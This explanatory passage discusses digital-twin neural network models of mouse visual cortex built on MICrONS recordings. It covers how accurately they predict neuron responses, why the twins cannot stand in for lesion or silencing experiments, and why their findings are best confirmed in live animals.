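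The twin also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, although it was trained only on natural videos. For the 11% of neurons most sensitive to orientation, its predictions of their preferred angle were typically within about 4 degrees of the measured angle. The MICrONS team destroyed the mouse's brain tissue to map the wiring, but researchers can still show new images to the twin.

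Even with full access to the twin, researchers still have to explain how it works, which involves the usual difficulties of interpreting a trained network. They also have to show that the mouse's brain works the same way, and accurate predictions aren't enough for that. The twin's core is built from standard components that engineers chose and doesn't model the mouse's own cells and synapses. Replacing the core's filters, which combine space and time, with ones that handle only space lowered accuracy by just 0.88%, so two different designs can predict the same neurons almost equally well.

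The twin's neurons also can't influence one another, because each is only an output of the core. Setting one to zero leaves all the others unchanged, whereas silencing a neuron in a mouse can affect every cell it signals to. This twin therefore can't replace the lesion and silencing experiments that neuroscientists use to test a circuit.

There is some evidence that twins capture more than a list of responses. The 512-number summaries helped predict which mouse neurons form synapses with each other, beyond what their physical closeness would suggest. In *The Functional Organization of Retinal Input to the Mouse Superior Colliculus*, a twin learned positions in the visual field for nerve endings from the eye, and these lined up with the endings' positions in the tissue. Both results connect what neurons respond to with anatomy, but neither shows how the circuit produces the responses.

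In *Dual-Feature Selectivity Enables Bidirectional Coding in Visual Cortical Neurons*, twins let researchers screen more than a million images per neuron, far more than any animal could watch. But the researchers acknowledge that their conclusions rely heavily on the twins rather than on direct experiments. They used only neurons that the twins predicted well and checked their findings on other models. That reduces the risk that one model's quirks produced the result, though models trained on similar recordings could share a mistake.

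The safest way to use a twin is to find a promising experiment on it and then run it on an animal. Testing on an animal is especially important outside the conditions of the original recordings. The twin in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that passively watched videos, so its predictions for a mouse that is hunting or finding its way home would need to be checked against new recordings.
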